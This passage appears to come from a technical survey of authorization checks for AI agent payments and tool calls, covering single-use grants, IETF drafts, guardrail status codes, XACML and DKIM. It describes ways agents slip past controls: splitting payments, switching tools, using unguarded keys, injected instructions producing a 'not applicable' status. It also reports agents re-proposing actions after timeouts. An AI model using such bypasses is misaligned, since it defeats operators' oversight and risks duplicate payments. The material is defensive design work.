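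| Step | Request A | Request B | Stored state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads ISSUED | | ISSUED |
| 2 | | Reads ISSUED | ISSUED |
| 3 | Writes CONSUMED and pays 500 dollars | | CONSUMED |
| 4 | | Writes CONSUMED and pays 500 dollars | CONSUMED |

Afterwards, the record shows one spent grant, but the supplier has received 1,000 dollars. Each request followed the rule, because the state was ISSUED when the request read it.

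The executor can prevent this by making the check, the update and the payment one indivisible step. In simplified code:

```python
def redeem(grant_id, call):
    with store.lock:              # only one request at a time
        grant = store.get(grant_id)
        if grant is None or grant.state != "ISSUED":
            return "DENY"
        if now() > grant.expires_at:
            grant.state = "EXPIRED"
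            return "DENY"
        if digest(call) != grant.call_digest:
            return "DENY"
        if not conditions_still_hold(grant):
            return "DENY"
        grant.state = "CONSUMED"
        run(call)
        return "EXECUTE"
```

Request B now has to wait for the lock. By the time it gets it, the state is CONSUMED, so the function returns DENY. A conditional database update can achieve the same result for the state by changing it to CONSUMED only if it is still ISSUED. The executor goes ahead only if the update changed a row.

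Wu and colleagues require the payment to be part of the indivisible step. This is practical if the payment is a change in the same database. But as Xu and colleagues point out, an executor's records and an outside service usually can't share a transaction, so the executor may mark the grant as used but have no record of whether the bank paid.

Revocation has to use the same lock. If the finance manager revokes the grant first, the executor denies the payment. If redemption comes first, the grant is already CONSUMED and her revocation has no effect. Her screen should show which happened, because pressing "revoke" may not have stopped the payment.

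Revoking a permission may also leave other work running. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that places a message in another system's queue and makes a reservation there. An operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's credential and sees the local program exit. The other system can still turn the reservation into a real transaction because it had already accepted the message.

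Zhu and Wang ran 17 tests without any outside provider. In the two runs that only cancelled the task, work already scheduled still took effect. The same happened in a run that withdrew the authorization centrally without sending the withdrawal to the point where the effect would occur. The software blocked the late work once that point had its own instruction to refuse the old authorization. EBL-Core's REVOKED state covers one grant, so it wouldn't find all the work an agent had already handed to others.

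### What the EBL-Core tests covered

The test version of EBL-Core is a Python program that handles only financial transfers. It contains an adjudicator, a separate verifier that recomputes each decision, and a store that keeps the state of every grant in memory, protected by a lock.

Wu and colleagues first ran 34 static test vectors, which are fixed inputs with known correct answers. The vectors included valid transfers, malformed transfers and each kind of bad evidence. All 34 produced the expected decision and reason, and the verifier's results matched. In another 15 checks, the researchers tampered with contracts and derivations, tried to get a grant from a denial, or tried to reuse a grant in a final state. All 15 gave the specified result.

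Wu and colleagues tested concurrency by sending 32 simultaneous requests to redeem the same grant. They ran this test 100 times, for 3,200 requests in all, and exactly one request succeeded in each run. They also ran 100 races between a revocation and a redemption. Every race ended in one valid final state, and no transfer took place after a revocation.

These results show that the specification is precise enough to turn into a working program. During development, however, the adjudicator and the verifier returned different reasons for rejecting a transfer with an empty target. One classified it as malformed and the other as a mismatch with the intent. Wu and colleagues corrected this, but two companies working from the written rules could easily produce the same inconsistency.

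Even with 3,200 attempts, the concurrency test mainly confirms that the lock is in the right place, because a lock in one program's memory is a standard way to make requests take turns. The reported tests don't include a version without the lock, which would have shown whether the requests arrived close enough together to expose the problem.

A real payment service would probably run on several machines, and a lock in one machine's memory doesn't stop another from accepting the same grant. A crash also erases memory, and restoring the grants from an old backup could make a spent grant ISSUED again. The tests cover none of this, and Wu and colleagues say they don't demonstrate production readiness.

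Xu and colleagues tested some of these failures on CapLease, which keeps its records in a database. They killed and restarted the software in 12,000 test schedules covering twelve points of failure. No spent authorization became usable again, and when the receiving service recognized repeated requests, no action ran twice. These are the developers' own results, and the results depend on a central database that nobody can roll back to an earlier state.

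Wu and colleagues also did not test whether independently written products would work together. Their adjudicator and verifier share the code that puts actions into a standard form and hashes them. If that code left out the recipient, both programs could accept a grant for a transfer to Alice as authorization for a transfer to Bob. The highest of EBL-Core's four conformance levels calls for tests across different implementations or runtimes, and these remain future work.

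### A fresh grant for the same payment

The executor can use a single-use grant only once, but somebody may be able to get another one. Suppose the executor pays invoice 4471 but its reply gets lost. The agent treats the payment as failed and requests it again. The old grant is CONSUMED, but if the issuer creates a new one, the executor will pay the supplier twice without breaking the single-use rule.

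Wu and colleagues' conditions for issuing a grant don't include a check on whether the same contract has already produced one. The treasury example is partly protected because the first transfer changes the balance, so the old contract no longer matches the context. For the invoice, the company would have to include "not yet paid" among the facts that the executor checks.

Xu and colleagues measured how readily agents make such repeat requests. They gave three families of models 282 high-risk actions and simulated an uncertain outcome, such as a timeout or a lost reply. Over 10,152 runs, the agents proposed an equivalent action again 39.8 percent of the time. The rate was 58.0 percent after a lost reply and 24.0 percent after a handover to another agent or a restart. Every run included an uncertain outcome, so the figures don't measure how often agents make repeat requests in ordinary use.

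A system that tracked only individual tokens issued a new one each time the agent repeated a request. So did SUDP, a published protocol whose single-use grants each cover one exact operation. CapLease instead stores the user's confirmation with the action and the number of times it may run. If the agent asks again, CapLease returns the existing record without adding uses. Xu and colleagues didn't test EBL-Core, but a company could add a similar record to it.

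The software also has to recognize when two requests mean the same thing. In a test on 324 pairs of equivalent calls, 13.9 percent were wrongly treated as different, and rules written for each tool reduced that share to 0.9 percent. Agents can make the comparison much harder. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, Zhou and Zhang (2026) warn that after a timeout an agent may change the arguments, split the request or switch tools. Two payments of 250 dollars have different digests from one payment of 500 dollars, so a check for repeated actions could miss them.

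A shared spending limit would prevent that case. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent that is allowed to buy one item asks two other agents to buy it. Each stays within its own limit of one, but together they buy two. The system can prevent this by having every agent reserve from the same allowance before it buys, and by checking the allowance and reserving from it in one indivisible step. For invoice 4471, an allowance of 500 dollars would stop a second payment however the agent divided it.

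### What EBL-Core leaves outside

EBL-Core starts after somebody has turned a request into a structured intent, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that the intent matches what the person meant. If an earlier step picks the wrong supplier, the grant will protect a payment to that supplier. The executor would catch a later change of recipient, but not the original mistake.

Evidence has a similar limit. VALID means that a record satisfies a policy's rules, such as those on its source and age. The source may still be dishonest, and an approver may not have understood what she approved.

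A CONSUMED grant doesn't prove that the money arrived either. In *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave that to records collected afterwards. Their model lists the records an auditor should have received by a given date. If the system called a tool and the report of the final result is overdue, the auditor can't call the records complete, even if all those received so far are authentic. They worked through constructed cases and didn't test the model on a running system.

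EBL-Core also can't guarantee that every payment passes through the execution boundary. If the agent can reach the bank through an administrator's page or a second key, it can pay without a grant. Wu and colleagues therefore expect anyone who deploys the design to state which effects it protects, which components can cause them, where the software checks grants, and which other routes are closed. In the invoice example, the company would have to find every key that can move money from its account and either revoke it or put it behind the same check.

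## Checking again where the action takes effect: drafts submitted to the IETF

Suppose the finance manager approves the 500 payment for invoice 4471 on Monday, but the executor doesn't send it until Friday. By then, other payments may have emptied the company's account, or the supplier may have closed A-118. The manager may have moved to a job without payment rights, or the company may have started to require two approvers. In each case, the signature on Monday's certificate still verifies, and the digest still matches the call.

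A long validity period therefore makes it more important to check again just before the payment. Three separate things need checking, and different parties have the necessary information. In this example, the bank is the provider, the service that owns the affected resource and carries out the action.

| What to recheck | Who has the current answer | A change this would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the certificate is still valid | Its issuer | The company withdrew the manager's approval |
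| Whether the current arguments match it | The executor, which has the call | The amount went from 500 to 5,000 dollars |
| Whether the provider's own state permits the payment | The bank | The account holds only 300 dollars |

A payment that passes one check may still fail another. The bank may have enough money available for a payment that the company no longer approves. The bank also has no record of which account the supplier agreed on or whether the company already paid the invoice by cheque, so the executor needs the company's own records to check both.

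The provider's recheck can have the same race condition as two simultaneous requests for one grant, because another payment may leave the account between the balance check and the transfer. The bank can avoid this by checking the balance and making the transfer in one step.

### Two authors with something to sell

Iman Schrock, who also wrote the draft on action identifiers, and S. Das have written IETF drafts about these checks. The drafts are individual submissions, not IETF standards. Each expires after six months unless its author replaces it, and has the standard notice on the front that it should be cited only as "work in progress". One of Schrock's drafts is labeled "Standards Track" on its first page, but this is the status he intends for it, not an IETF decision.

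Schrock works for EMILIA Protocol, Inc., and his drafts build on that company's formats. Das describes himself as an independent inventor and has an international patent application covering related ideas. He also argues in one draft that AI labs lose business customers because they lack a mechanism like his. These interests are a reason to look for outside tests of the designs, but there are very few.

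### Hashing the form instead of the description

In *tool_use Is Not invoke()* (Das, 2026), a tool call has no effect until the function `enforce()` has checked it. The function sits in the software that runs the agent, between the model's output and the tool. Like redemption in EBL-Core, it checks the live arguments against the approved digest and uses up the one-time authority before returning "allow". It also rejects an authority meant for a different executor.

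The companion draft, *Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026), explains why a general permission to "use tools" for a session isn't enough. The permission goes out of date when the company's policy or the destination changes. It also doesn't cover any arguments, so software could treat approval of a search as approval of a transfer. Das assigns version numbers, called epochs, to the policy and the list of revocations. An authority issued under revocation epoch 7 stops working at epoch 8. This makes a withdrawal easy to detect, but if the whole company shares one epoch, a single revocation cancels every unused authority.

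The rules are most useful for agents that operate a web browser. As with the Verifiable Action Card, Das relies on the form itself, so the software must hash the form's live values and ignore the model's description of the click. If the software can't read the fields, it must refuse the click or escalate it. Approval also becomes void if the site changes, so approval for a checkout page at `pay.example` doesn't work at `pay.example-evil`.

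The digest can match even when something has changed, because some arguments only refer to data stored elsewhere. A checkout form may contain an order number while the site keeps the price on its own server. In one of Das's examples, an agent deploys the `main` branch of a code repository to production. The digest of the word "main" stays the same even if people add code to the branch before the deployment. Someone has to include the exact version of the code in the approved action, or look it up again before deploying.

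Das's test program passes all ten of its automated tests, including those for changed arguments, a reused authority, a swapped tool server and a changed site. In the tests that should end in refusal, the fake tool never ran, which is better evidence of refusal than a "denied" log entry. But Das wrote both the program and the tests, and all the data are synthetic. He has published the code, so others can repeat the tests.

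### A signature from the person who approved

An authority that matches the call doesn't show who approved it. Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, describes a record that the approver signs before the action runs. The signature covers:

- a hash of the exact action;
- a nonce, so that each approval is distinct;
- the audience, which is the service that is supposed to rely on the approval;
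- the start and end of the validity period;
- a hash of the policy version in force.

The audience field prevents someone from using an approval meant for one payment service at another. In the draft's example, an agent proposes a wire transfer of $2.4 million, the policy requires two approvers, and each approval lasts 15 minutes. Under those settings, Monday's approval of invoice 4471 would have expired the same day. The provider still needs to check again, because an account can run out of money within 15 minutes.

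Schrock recommends that approvers keep their signing keys on their own devices and unlock them with a fingerprint or a PIN. The operator of the approval service then can't forge their signatures. The operator could still register its own key under an approver's name if it controlled the directory of approvers, so Schrock wants the company to control that directory, or at least to countersign each new entry.

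He calls the signed record "evidence, not authorization". Software that checks it before an action returns SATISFIED, REFUSE or INDETERMINATE. After SATISFIED, the company's authorization server still has to decide whether to allow the payment. The checking software must also evaluate the current policy again. If it can't get the current policy, it returns INDETERMINATE, which doesn't count as a pass.

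After the payment, an auditor can verify the finished receipt on a computer with no network connection. This establishes that the approval was genuine, but not that it is still current. If the company revokes the manager's key an hour after the payment, the receipt still verifies, which is what an auditor wants because the approval was valid at the time. The offline check isn't enough for an executor that is about to pay, because it needs the approval's current status.

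Where the check happens matters as much as what it covers. In the strongest of Schrock's three classes, the system of record, such as the bank's payment system, itself verifies the evidence and the current grant, then marks the grant as used in its own records. In the middle class, a gateway between the agent and the payment key does this, and anyone who controls the gateway's code can bypass the check. The weakest class only produces records for auditors. A company can install the gateway by itself, but the strongest class requires the bank to change its payment system.

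Schrock acknowledges the main weakness, which is that the approver may sign one payment while her screen shows another. The signing software must build its display from the same data it hashes. For the largest payments, the amount and recipient must also appear on a second screen that the operator of the approval service doesn't control, but neither measure proves that she read what was displayed.

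The pre-execution record has also had little testing. It has one reference verifier and 27 test cases, all from the project's own repository. In July 2026, an outside developer's program passed 164 of the project's published tests, but those tests didn't cover the pre-execution record, which Schrock added in August.

### What the executor does, in order

Schrock's other draft, *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects* (2026), is about the executor. A payment may arrive with a login credential, a policy decision and a manager's signature, each of them valid, and the executor needs a rule for combining them. The draft sets this order:

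1. Build the action from facts that the executor controls, and freeze it.
2. Verify each piece of evidence under its own rules.
3. Check that each piece refers to this exact action.
4. Check that together they meet the company's requirements.
5. Decide whether current policy permits the action now.
6. Use up the one-time authority, or reserve the amount from a budget.
7. Store a record that the request is about to go out.
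8. Send the request.
9. Classify the outcome.

The company chooses the requirements and the trusted keys, and whoever presents the evidence can't change them. Otherwise an attacker could attach a valid signature along with instructions to trust the key that made it. Steps 2 and 5 are separate because a manager can have a current login without having approved this payment, and her key can be revoked after she has genuinely approved it.

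A company can also require evidence of where each argument came from. It could refuse any payment whose account number came from an untrusted message, while still accepting a memo line from the same message. For invoice 4471, that rule would block the payment to account B-902 if the account number came from the invoice. But the evidence is a signed statement from other software, and Schrock points out that a valid signature doesn't prove the statement true.

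Step 1 deals with arguments like the branch name `main`. Schrock warns that destinations, exchange rates and the latest version of a branch can all change after an approval, so the action has to include their exact values or the executor has to check them again.

### The bank pays and the reply gets lost

The hardest case comes after all these checks have passed. The executor sends the 500 payment and the bank makes it, but the bank's reply gets lost, and the executor times out after 30 seconds.

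The executor cannot distinguish this from a request that never reached the bank. The text-only rail had the same problem with the two invoice payments. The executor needs other information to decide whether to retry after a timeout, because always retrying will sometimes pay the supplier twice and never retrying will sometimes leave the supplier unpaid.

Schrock's draft therefore has three outcomes. EXECUTED requires reliable evidence that the payment happened, and FAILED requires reliable evidence that it didn't. Everything else is INDETERMINATE, including a timeout, a lost connection or a crash. Many programs treat any error as a failure and try again, so a lost reply can cause a second payment.

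Three mechanisms can help, and they do different jobs:

| Mechanism | If the bank paid | If the request never arrived | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent grant | The executor refuses to pay again, but doesn't know that the first payment worked | The executor also refuses, and the supplier stays unpaid | The executor's own stored record |
| Idempotency key | The bank recognizes the repeated request and returns the first result | The bank makes the payment for the first time | The bank's support, and the same key on every attempt |
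| Query of the bank's records | The executor finds the payment | The executor can learn that no payment took place | Authenticated access to complete, current records |

A spent grant limits the damage without settling what happened, and it stops helping once the issuer supplies a new one.

An idempotency key is an identifier that the executor sends with a payment and with any retry. The bank stores the key with the result, so a second request with the same key doesn't cause a second payment. This is often the most convenient of the three, because the executor can resend the request without finding out what happened to the first one. The key doesn't prevent a second payment if the agent starts over and the software creates a new key, or if the bank deletes the old key before a late retry arrives. The bank should also reject a known key that comes with a different amount.

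Schrock requires a stable identifier or idempotency key where the provider supports one, but he doesn't let the executor rely on it to retry. The executor may not reuse the authorization or the identifier until someone has established the outcome. This is stricter than necessary for a bank that handles repeated keys reliably, but it is a sensible default for a provider whose handling is uncertain. The identifier is still useful for finding the payment in the provider's records.

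The query is the only one of the three that can establish the outcome without sending the payment again. Schrock calls this step reconciliation. The executor must authenticate the bank's answer and match it to the original payment, including the identifier, amount and account. An unsigned notification or the agent's own assurance doesn't count. An empty search result doesn't prove that the payment failed, because the request may still be waiting in a queue. If the bank's records establish that the payment did not happen, the company can try again, but only as a new action that repeats all the steps.

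For invoice 4471, the sensible procedure is to use up the grant, send the payment with an idempotency key, and query the bank after a timeout. In the meantime, the agent should receive "outcome unknown". If it receives an ordinary error message instead, it may propose the payment again, as agents often did after a lost reply in Xu and colleagues' tests.

Das's rule for retries can still allow a double payment after a lost reply. Once the executor has used up an authority, a retry must either fetch the original result or count as a new action. After a lost reply, there may be no original result to fetch. A new action can get a new authority, which allows the same double payment as a fresh grant in EBL-Core.

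Das's drafts also differ on how closely they tie the payment to using up the authority. The sample procedure in his companion draft does both in one indivisible step. The newer tool-binding draft acknowledges, as Xu and colleagues do, that a local database can't include a remote payment in such a step. It lists idempotency keys and checks at the destination among the possible remedies, but the test program includes none of them.

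A crash produces the same uncertainty, because an executor that stops after using up the authority may or may not have sent the payment. Step 7 in Schrock's order exists for this case. After a restart, the stored record shows that a request may have gone out, so the executor treats the outcome as INDETERMINATE and queries the bank. One test Das recommends is to stop the program at this point, restart it and confirm that it doesn't call the tool again. Schrock and Das both prefer a late payment to a double one, which is the right choice for most invoices.

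### The user's rights and drafts that wait

AWS's downstream authorization instead limits an agent to the rights of the user it acts for. This addresses the confused deputy problem, because the agent can't use a powerful company key to do something its user couldn't. It also helps when the user's rights change. If the manager loses her payment rights on Thursday and the payment service checks her current rights on Friday, the service will refuse the agent too.

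But the user's rights may still be much wider than her request. If the manager is allowed to pay up to 10,000 dollars to any account, both versions of the invoice payment pass the check.

OpenPort, the gateway on which Zhu and Wang built their intent certificates, can turn a write into a draft for a person to review. Review lengthens the delay between the request and the write, so OpenPort also has to handle replayed requests and records that change while a draft waits. Suppose an agent drafts a new phone number for a supplier, and a colleague enters a different one before the reviewer opens the draft. The reviewer's approval then applies to an outdated version of the record. A gateway that compares the record's version at drafting and at execution can stop the write and require a new review.

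Requiring that nothing has changed since Monday would be too strict for a busy bank account, whose balance changes with every payment. A more useful condition is that the account still holds at least 500 dollars.

### Delay and dependence on other services

Das's local checks, which hash the arguments and update a local record, add practically no delay to an agent's work. Over 500 runs, he measured a median of about 65 microseconds, and 99 percent of the checks finished within 177 microseconds. He puts a typical model call at 200 to 2,000 milliseconds.

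The figures don't refute the objection, because the measurement leaves out network travel, remote policy lookups, human approval and the payment itself, which make up most of a recheck with an issuer or a bank. Some of the delay is avoidable, since a bank that checks the balance as part of the payment doesn't need a separate request from the executor. A query after a timeout adds delay only when something has already gone wrong.

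Dependence on outside services is the more serious objection. Both authors require the executor to refuse if it can't get a required answer, so an outage at the issuer's status service would stop every payment that needs it. An attacker who can't forge an approval could still knock that service offline. Dependence on the bank matters less, because nobody can pay through it while it is down.

A company can reduce the dependence by accepting a stored status for a limited time. With a limit of five minutes, a short outage wouldn't stop payments whose status the executor had just fetched, but a revoked approval could keep working for up to five minutes. Schrock leaves the maximum age to the company, which is reasonable because a sensible limit for a $20 refund is probably too long for a $2.4 million transfer.

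Some calls, such as a weather lookup, don't need the full procedure. Das lets routine searches run on local checks, while payments, new tools and unknown destinations can require a fresh policy lookup. Schrock reserves signed approvals for rare, high-risk actions, partly because people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them.

Refusing by default is harder to defend when doing nothing is dangerous. Das extends his rule to physical systems such as industrial controls and medical devices, where he accepts no alternative to refusal. A supplier can usually wait a day for 500 dollars, but if an agent is trying to close a valve on a leaking pipe and the approval service is down, a refusal lets the leak continue. For such actions, operators need to decide in advance which commands may run without a fresh approval.

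## Reporting a check that does not apply: email, access control and AI guardrails

A check has to return a result even when a message contains nothing for it to examine. If that result looks like approval, other software may treat it that way. NeMo Guardrails has this problem in its message check, a function that runs a company's input and output rails on existing messages without generating a reply from the main model. NVIDIA's *Checking Messages Against Rails* lists three statuses, PASSED, MODIFIED and BLOCKED.

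The function normally selects rails by message role, running input rails on user messages and output rails on assistant messages. If the list contains neither kind of message, no rail runs and the function returns PASSED. NVIDIA documented this result for version 0.21.0 without a warning. The current version still returns PASSED, but NVIDIA now explains that on IORails the status means only that no rail blocked the messages, which includes cases where there was nothing to check.

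### When PASSED means that nothing ran

Suppose the agent writes no text and calls `pay_invoice` with 5,000 dollars and account B-902. The company sends this assistant message to the message check on IORails. There is no text for the output rails to check, so IORails skips them and returns PASSED. The tool-call validator doesn't run because the message check never runs tool rails. Code that treats PASSED as permission to make the call would send the money without any check.

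NVIDIA skips the rails because a rail that needs text might fail without it, and the failure would look like a block. An ordinary turn could then stop unnecessarily. This justifies letting the conversation continue, but a different status would allow that just as well. NVIDIA tells developers who need proof that a rail ran to first confirm that the message exists and isn't empty.

The function also returns PASSED if a developer gives it an empty list of rail types. It raises an error if the developer asks for output rails and the configuration has none, but it does not report a missing message.

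The function can return PASSED even when a rail has changed a message. When it checks a user message and an assistant message together, it compares only the assistant's text before and after the rails run. If a rail removes a card number from the user's message but doesn't change the reply, the status is PASSED, and the application may keep using the original message, which still contains the card number.

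When a rail fails to run, IORails returns BLOCKED, which is the safe choice, but the accompanying text mentions an internal error instead of giving the usual refusal. NVIDIA's tool-calling guide explains that a similar difference in wording lets a caller tell an outage, which is worth retrying, from a policy decision, which isn't. For the message check, however, NVIDIA tells developers to rely on the status and not to match on the text. Because the status is BLOCKED in both cases and the documented result has no error field, a program that follows this advice can't tell from the result whether to retry.

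The checking service in NVIDIA's separate NeMo Platform reports only two statuses, "success" and "blocked", for the whole request and for each rail. In a sample from NVIDIA's *Running Checks with Guardrails*, a user asks how to collect a life insurance policy and the assistant replies, "You are stupid." The input rail's status is "blocked" and the output rail's is "success". NVIDIA doesn't comment on the "success", which could mean that the output rail misjudged the insult or that it didn't run after the input rail blocked the question.

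### Bedrock's count of guarded characters

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, has a text check that also works without calling a model. According to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), the response contains an action, either GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED or NONE. It can also contain the number of characters the guardrail covered and the total number of characters. AWS's *GuardrailImageCoverage* defines the same two counts for images.

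If Bedrock guarded 2,000 of 10,000 characters and returned NONE, the result covers a fifth of the text. Reporting the character counts with the result is more informative than reporting only PASSED, because it shows how much the guardrail checked as well as what it found.

However, the total includes only what the application sent to Bedrock. "I will pay invoice 4471 as agreed" has 33 characters, so Bedrock could accurately report that it checked 33 out of 33, even if the payment call went to the executor by another route without being checked.

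The counts may also be missing, because both are optional in AWS's *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage*. AWS's sample response for a harmless sentence has the action NONE, an empty assessment and no counts. Software that reads the response shouldn't treat missing counts as full coverage. By default, the response lists only the problems the guardrail detected. Developers can ask for the full output, which also lists filters that found nothing, except word lists and custom patterns.

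### Access control when no policy matches

Designers of access control systems dealt with this problem long before AI agents existed. XACML 3.0 (OASIS, 2013), a standard language for writing and evaluating access policies, gives the decision point four possible answers: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable and Indeterminate. NotApplicable means that the decision point has no policy for the request. Indeterminate means that it couldn't evaluate the request, for example because an attribute was missing or the network failed.

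What happens next depends on the enforcement point, and OASIS describes three kinds:

| Decision | Base | Deny-biased | Permit-biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Deny | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| NotApplicable | Undefined | Refuses | Allows |
| Indeterminate | Undefined | Refuses | Allows |

Permit can also come with obligations, such as logging the payment. The base and deny-biased kinds may then allow access only if they understand and can carry out the obligations.

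For payments, only a deny-biased enforcement point makes sense. With a permit-biased one, an attacker who can't get a Permit could cause an error, perhaps by cutting the connection to the policy store, and the payment would go through. OASIS is inconsistent about this. In its security chapter, it requires an enforcement point to refuse without an explicit Permit, but in its functional rules it defines a permit-biased kind and leaves the base kind's behaviour open. A company that buys an XACML product therefore has to find out which kind it is getting.

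NotApplicable is especially risky because a difference in spelling can cause it. OASIS notes that many web servers treat NotApplicable as Permit and that the same web address can be written in several valid ways. If a policy protects `/payroll/` and somebody requests the same address as `/public/../payroll/`, a simple matching rule may find no policy. Similarly, a policy that covers the tool `pay_invoice` no longer matches if a developer renames the tool `invoice_pay`. OASIS recommends adding a policy that denies everything the other policies don't cover. A newer OASIS draft keeps the same four decisions, including NotApplicable.

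### Two kinds of "none" in email

A server that receives an email can test whether it came from the domain that appears to have sent it. One method is DKIM, in which the sending domain signs parts of the message. The server writes the outcome into a header for other mail software to read. *Authentication-Results Header Field* (Kucherawy, 2019) defines the permitted results.

An email's Authentication-Results header can use the word "none" in two ways. If "none" stands alone, the server performed no authentication, so the message may or may not have a DKIM signature. If the header contains `dkim=none`, the message had no DKIM signature to verify. The same difference exists between a tool-call check that didn't run and a turn that contained no tool call.

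DKIM also has two error results. The server uses "temperror" for a problem that is probably temporary, such as a failure to fetch the sender's public key, and "permerror" for one that a retry is unlikely to fix, such as a missing header field. Other software can therefore tell whether a retry is likely to help, which it can't tell from NeMo's BLOCKED status.

The "policy" result covers signatures that the receiving organization won't accept, even if they verify. Kucherawy's example is a valid signature that doesn't cover the subject line. Anyone could change the subject without breaking the signature, so a cautious organization can report "policy" instead of "pass". Similarly, if an action digest omits the currency, anyone could change the currency without changing the digest.

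Mail software can still deliver an unsigned message, and the DKIM specification recommends treating a message that fails verification as if it were unsigned. This is a sensible default for email because the recipient can read the message and decide what to do. An executor that followed the same rule would make a payment before anyone had decided whether to allow it.

### MCP's rules for web and local connections

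Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), from the July revision, still makes authorization optional overall, and its rules differ by transport. Servers that support authorization over the web should follow a procedure based on OAuth, a common standard for granting one program limited access to another. Servers that run as a local subprocess should not follow that procedure and instead take their credentials from the environment, the settings the process receives when it starts. Custom transports must follow established security practices for their protocol.

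Over the web, the client has to send an access token with every request, and the server has to check that the token is valid and was issued for this server. If the token is missing or invalid, the server returns error 401. If it is valid but doesn't cover the operation, the server returns error 403 and should list the permissions (scopes) the client needs.

This token check does not apply to a local server, but that doesn't make the server harmless or authorize its calls. The server's environment may contain the company's bank key, and with that key the server can pay 5,000 dollars to B-902 without handling a token.

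The web procedure might not stop the payment either. A scope such as `payments:write` covers both versions of invoice 4471. The specification lets a server choose the required scopes based on a call's arguments, so the server could require a higher scope for payments above 1,000 dollars. But it would still have to check the account separately, unless someone created a scope for each account.

### Five statuses

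Three facts about a check are enough to choose its status: whether it had an object, whether it ran on that object, and whether it reached a verdict. In code:

```python
def check_status(has_object, ran, verdict):
    if has_object is False:              # known to be absent
        return "not applicable"
    if not ran:
        return "not evaluated"
    if verdict not in ("allow", "deny"):
        return "error"
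    return "passed" if verdict == "allow" else "blocked"
```

The first line of the function tests specifically for `False` because `has_object` can also be `None`, which means it is unknown whether there was a tool call. In that case the result is "not evaluated" unless the check ran. If the function treated `None` as `False`, a parsing failure could make it report a turn that contained a payment as having none.

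The older vocabularies fit this set imperfectly. DKIM's "none" corresponds to "not applicable", and its two error results correspond to "error", as does XACML's Indeterminate. XACML's NotApplicable, despite its name, is closer to "not evaluated", because an XACML request always concerns access that somebody wants. If no policy covers a payment, there is still a payment to authorize, and nobody has decided whether to allow it.

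NeMo Guardrails' MODIFIED result has no counterpart here. If a check rewrites text, a company can record "passed" and keep the new wording, but a changed tool call needs its own check.

Each check needs its own status, since one turn can contain both text and a call:

| Turn | Text filter | Tool-call authorization | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent only writes "The invoice is due on Friday" | Passed | Not applicable | The user gets the reply and no tool runs |
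| The agent calls `pay_invoice` and writes nothing | Not applicable | Passed or blocked | The executor pays only if authorization passed for this exact call |
| The agent streams text and a call past a checker that doesn't read streams | Not evaluated | Not evaluated | The user may already have read the text, but the executor holds the call |
| The agent writes a sentence and makes a call while the authorization service is down | Passed | Error | The user gets the sentence and the executor doesn't pay |

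Google's engine, which doesn't evaluate streamed responses, is an example of the third row. Reporting "not applicable" for those responses would be wrong because they can contain a payment.

The text-only rail from the invoice example can report that authorization is not applicable on its own transport, but it cannot report that the turn has no tool call. Its "not applicable" status should therefore name the transport it refers to.

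### Which status lets a tool call run

An executor should run a call only after that exact call has been authorized. "Not applicable", "not evaluated" and "error" don't authorize a call, so the executor refuses it in all three cases. The people running the system respond to each result differently. "Not applicable" normally needs no action, and the conversation can continue. Someone has to find out why the check didn't run if the result is "not evaluated", and repair the checker or try again if it is "error".

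"Passed" is enough only when it comes from the authorization check, not from a text filter or a schema validator.

A common programming shortcut gets this wrong. An executor might collect the statuses of all the checks and ask whether every one of them is "passed". In Python, that test succeeds when there are no checks:

```python
all(status == "passed" for status in [])    # True
```

This is logically correct because an empty list contains no status that fails the test. But allowing a payment on that basis repeats NeMo's mistake of reporting PASSED for an empty list of rails. The executor should look up the authorization result by name and refuse the payment if the result is missing.

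Treating a message as passed because it wasn't blocked is just as risky. NVIDIA's sample code for the message check handles BLOCKED and MODIFIED separately, then prints "Input passed validation" for anything else. This works with three statuses, but if NVIDIA added "not applicable" or "error", programs copied from the sample would treat both as a pass. Code that explicitly requires "passed" would reject a status it didn't recognize.

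### How one agent gets both 99.5 and 95 percent

Suppose a company's agent completes 1,000 turns. In 900 of them it makes no tool call. The other 100 turns contain one call each, and the authorization check passes 95 and blocks five. If the company counts the 900 as passes, the pass rate is

(900 + 95) / 1,000 = 99.5 percent.

Among the turns where the check applied, it is

95 / 100 = 95 percent.

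The 95 percent figure should appear with the share of turns the check applied to, which was 10 percent. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the 95 percent is based on 100 calls or on 20.

Let a be the share of turns with a call and b the share of those calls that the check blocks. The first calculation gives 1 − ab, here 1 − 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.995. An agent that makes a call in only 1 percent of its turns and has half its calls blocked gets the same score, 1 − 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.995. The second agent is doing much worse, because each of its calls is ten times as likely to be blocked, but the headline figure doesn't show this.

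The same figure can also fall when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the company starts using the agent for more payments, and the agent makes 500 calls in 1,000 turns. If the check still blocks 5 percent of calls, it blocks 25. The first rate drops to 97.5 percent, while the rate among applicable turns stays at 95 percent.

A report should count unevaluated calls separately. Suppose 20 of the original 100 calls went through a stream that the checker couldn't read, and it passed 76 of the other 80 and blocked four. The pass rate among evaluated calls is still 95 percent, but the check covered only 80 percent of the calls. If it had run on all 100, the pass rate could have been anywhere from 76 percent (all 20 blocked) to 96 percent (all 20 passed). A company that labels the 20 "not applicable" would report a 95 percent pass rate with full coverage and might never look for the missing calls.

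### Who may declare a check inapplicable

A "not applicable" result turns off a check for one turn, so an attacker would want to produce it. The model shouldn't be able to produce that result, because an injected instruction could cause it to label a payment as ordinary text. The user, the tool server and the software that sends the request shouldn't be able to produce it either.

The authentication header in an email often has no signature or other protection, so anyone could write `dkim=pass` into a message before sending it. Kucherawy's standard therefore requires the receiving organization to remove any incoming header labeled as coming from its own checkers, so that the only such headers left are those added inside the organization. A company can do the same at the gateway in front of its executor by deleting every check status that arrives from outside and adding its own. OASIS similarly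 advises enforcement points to verify the identity of the decision point, since an impostor could send false decisions.

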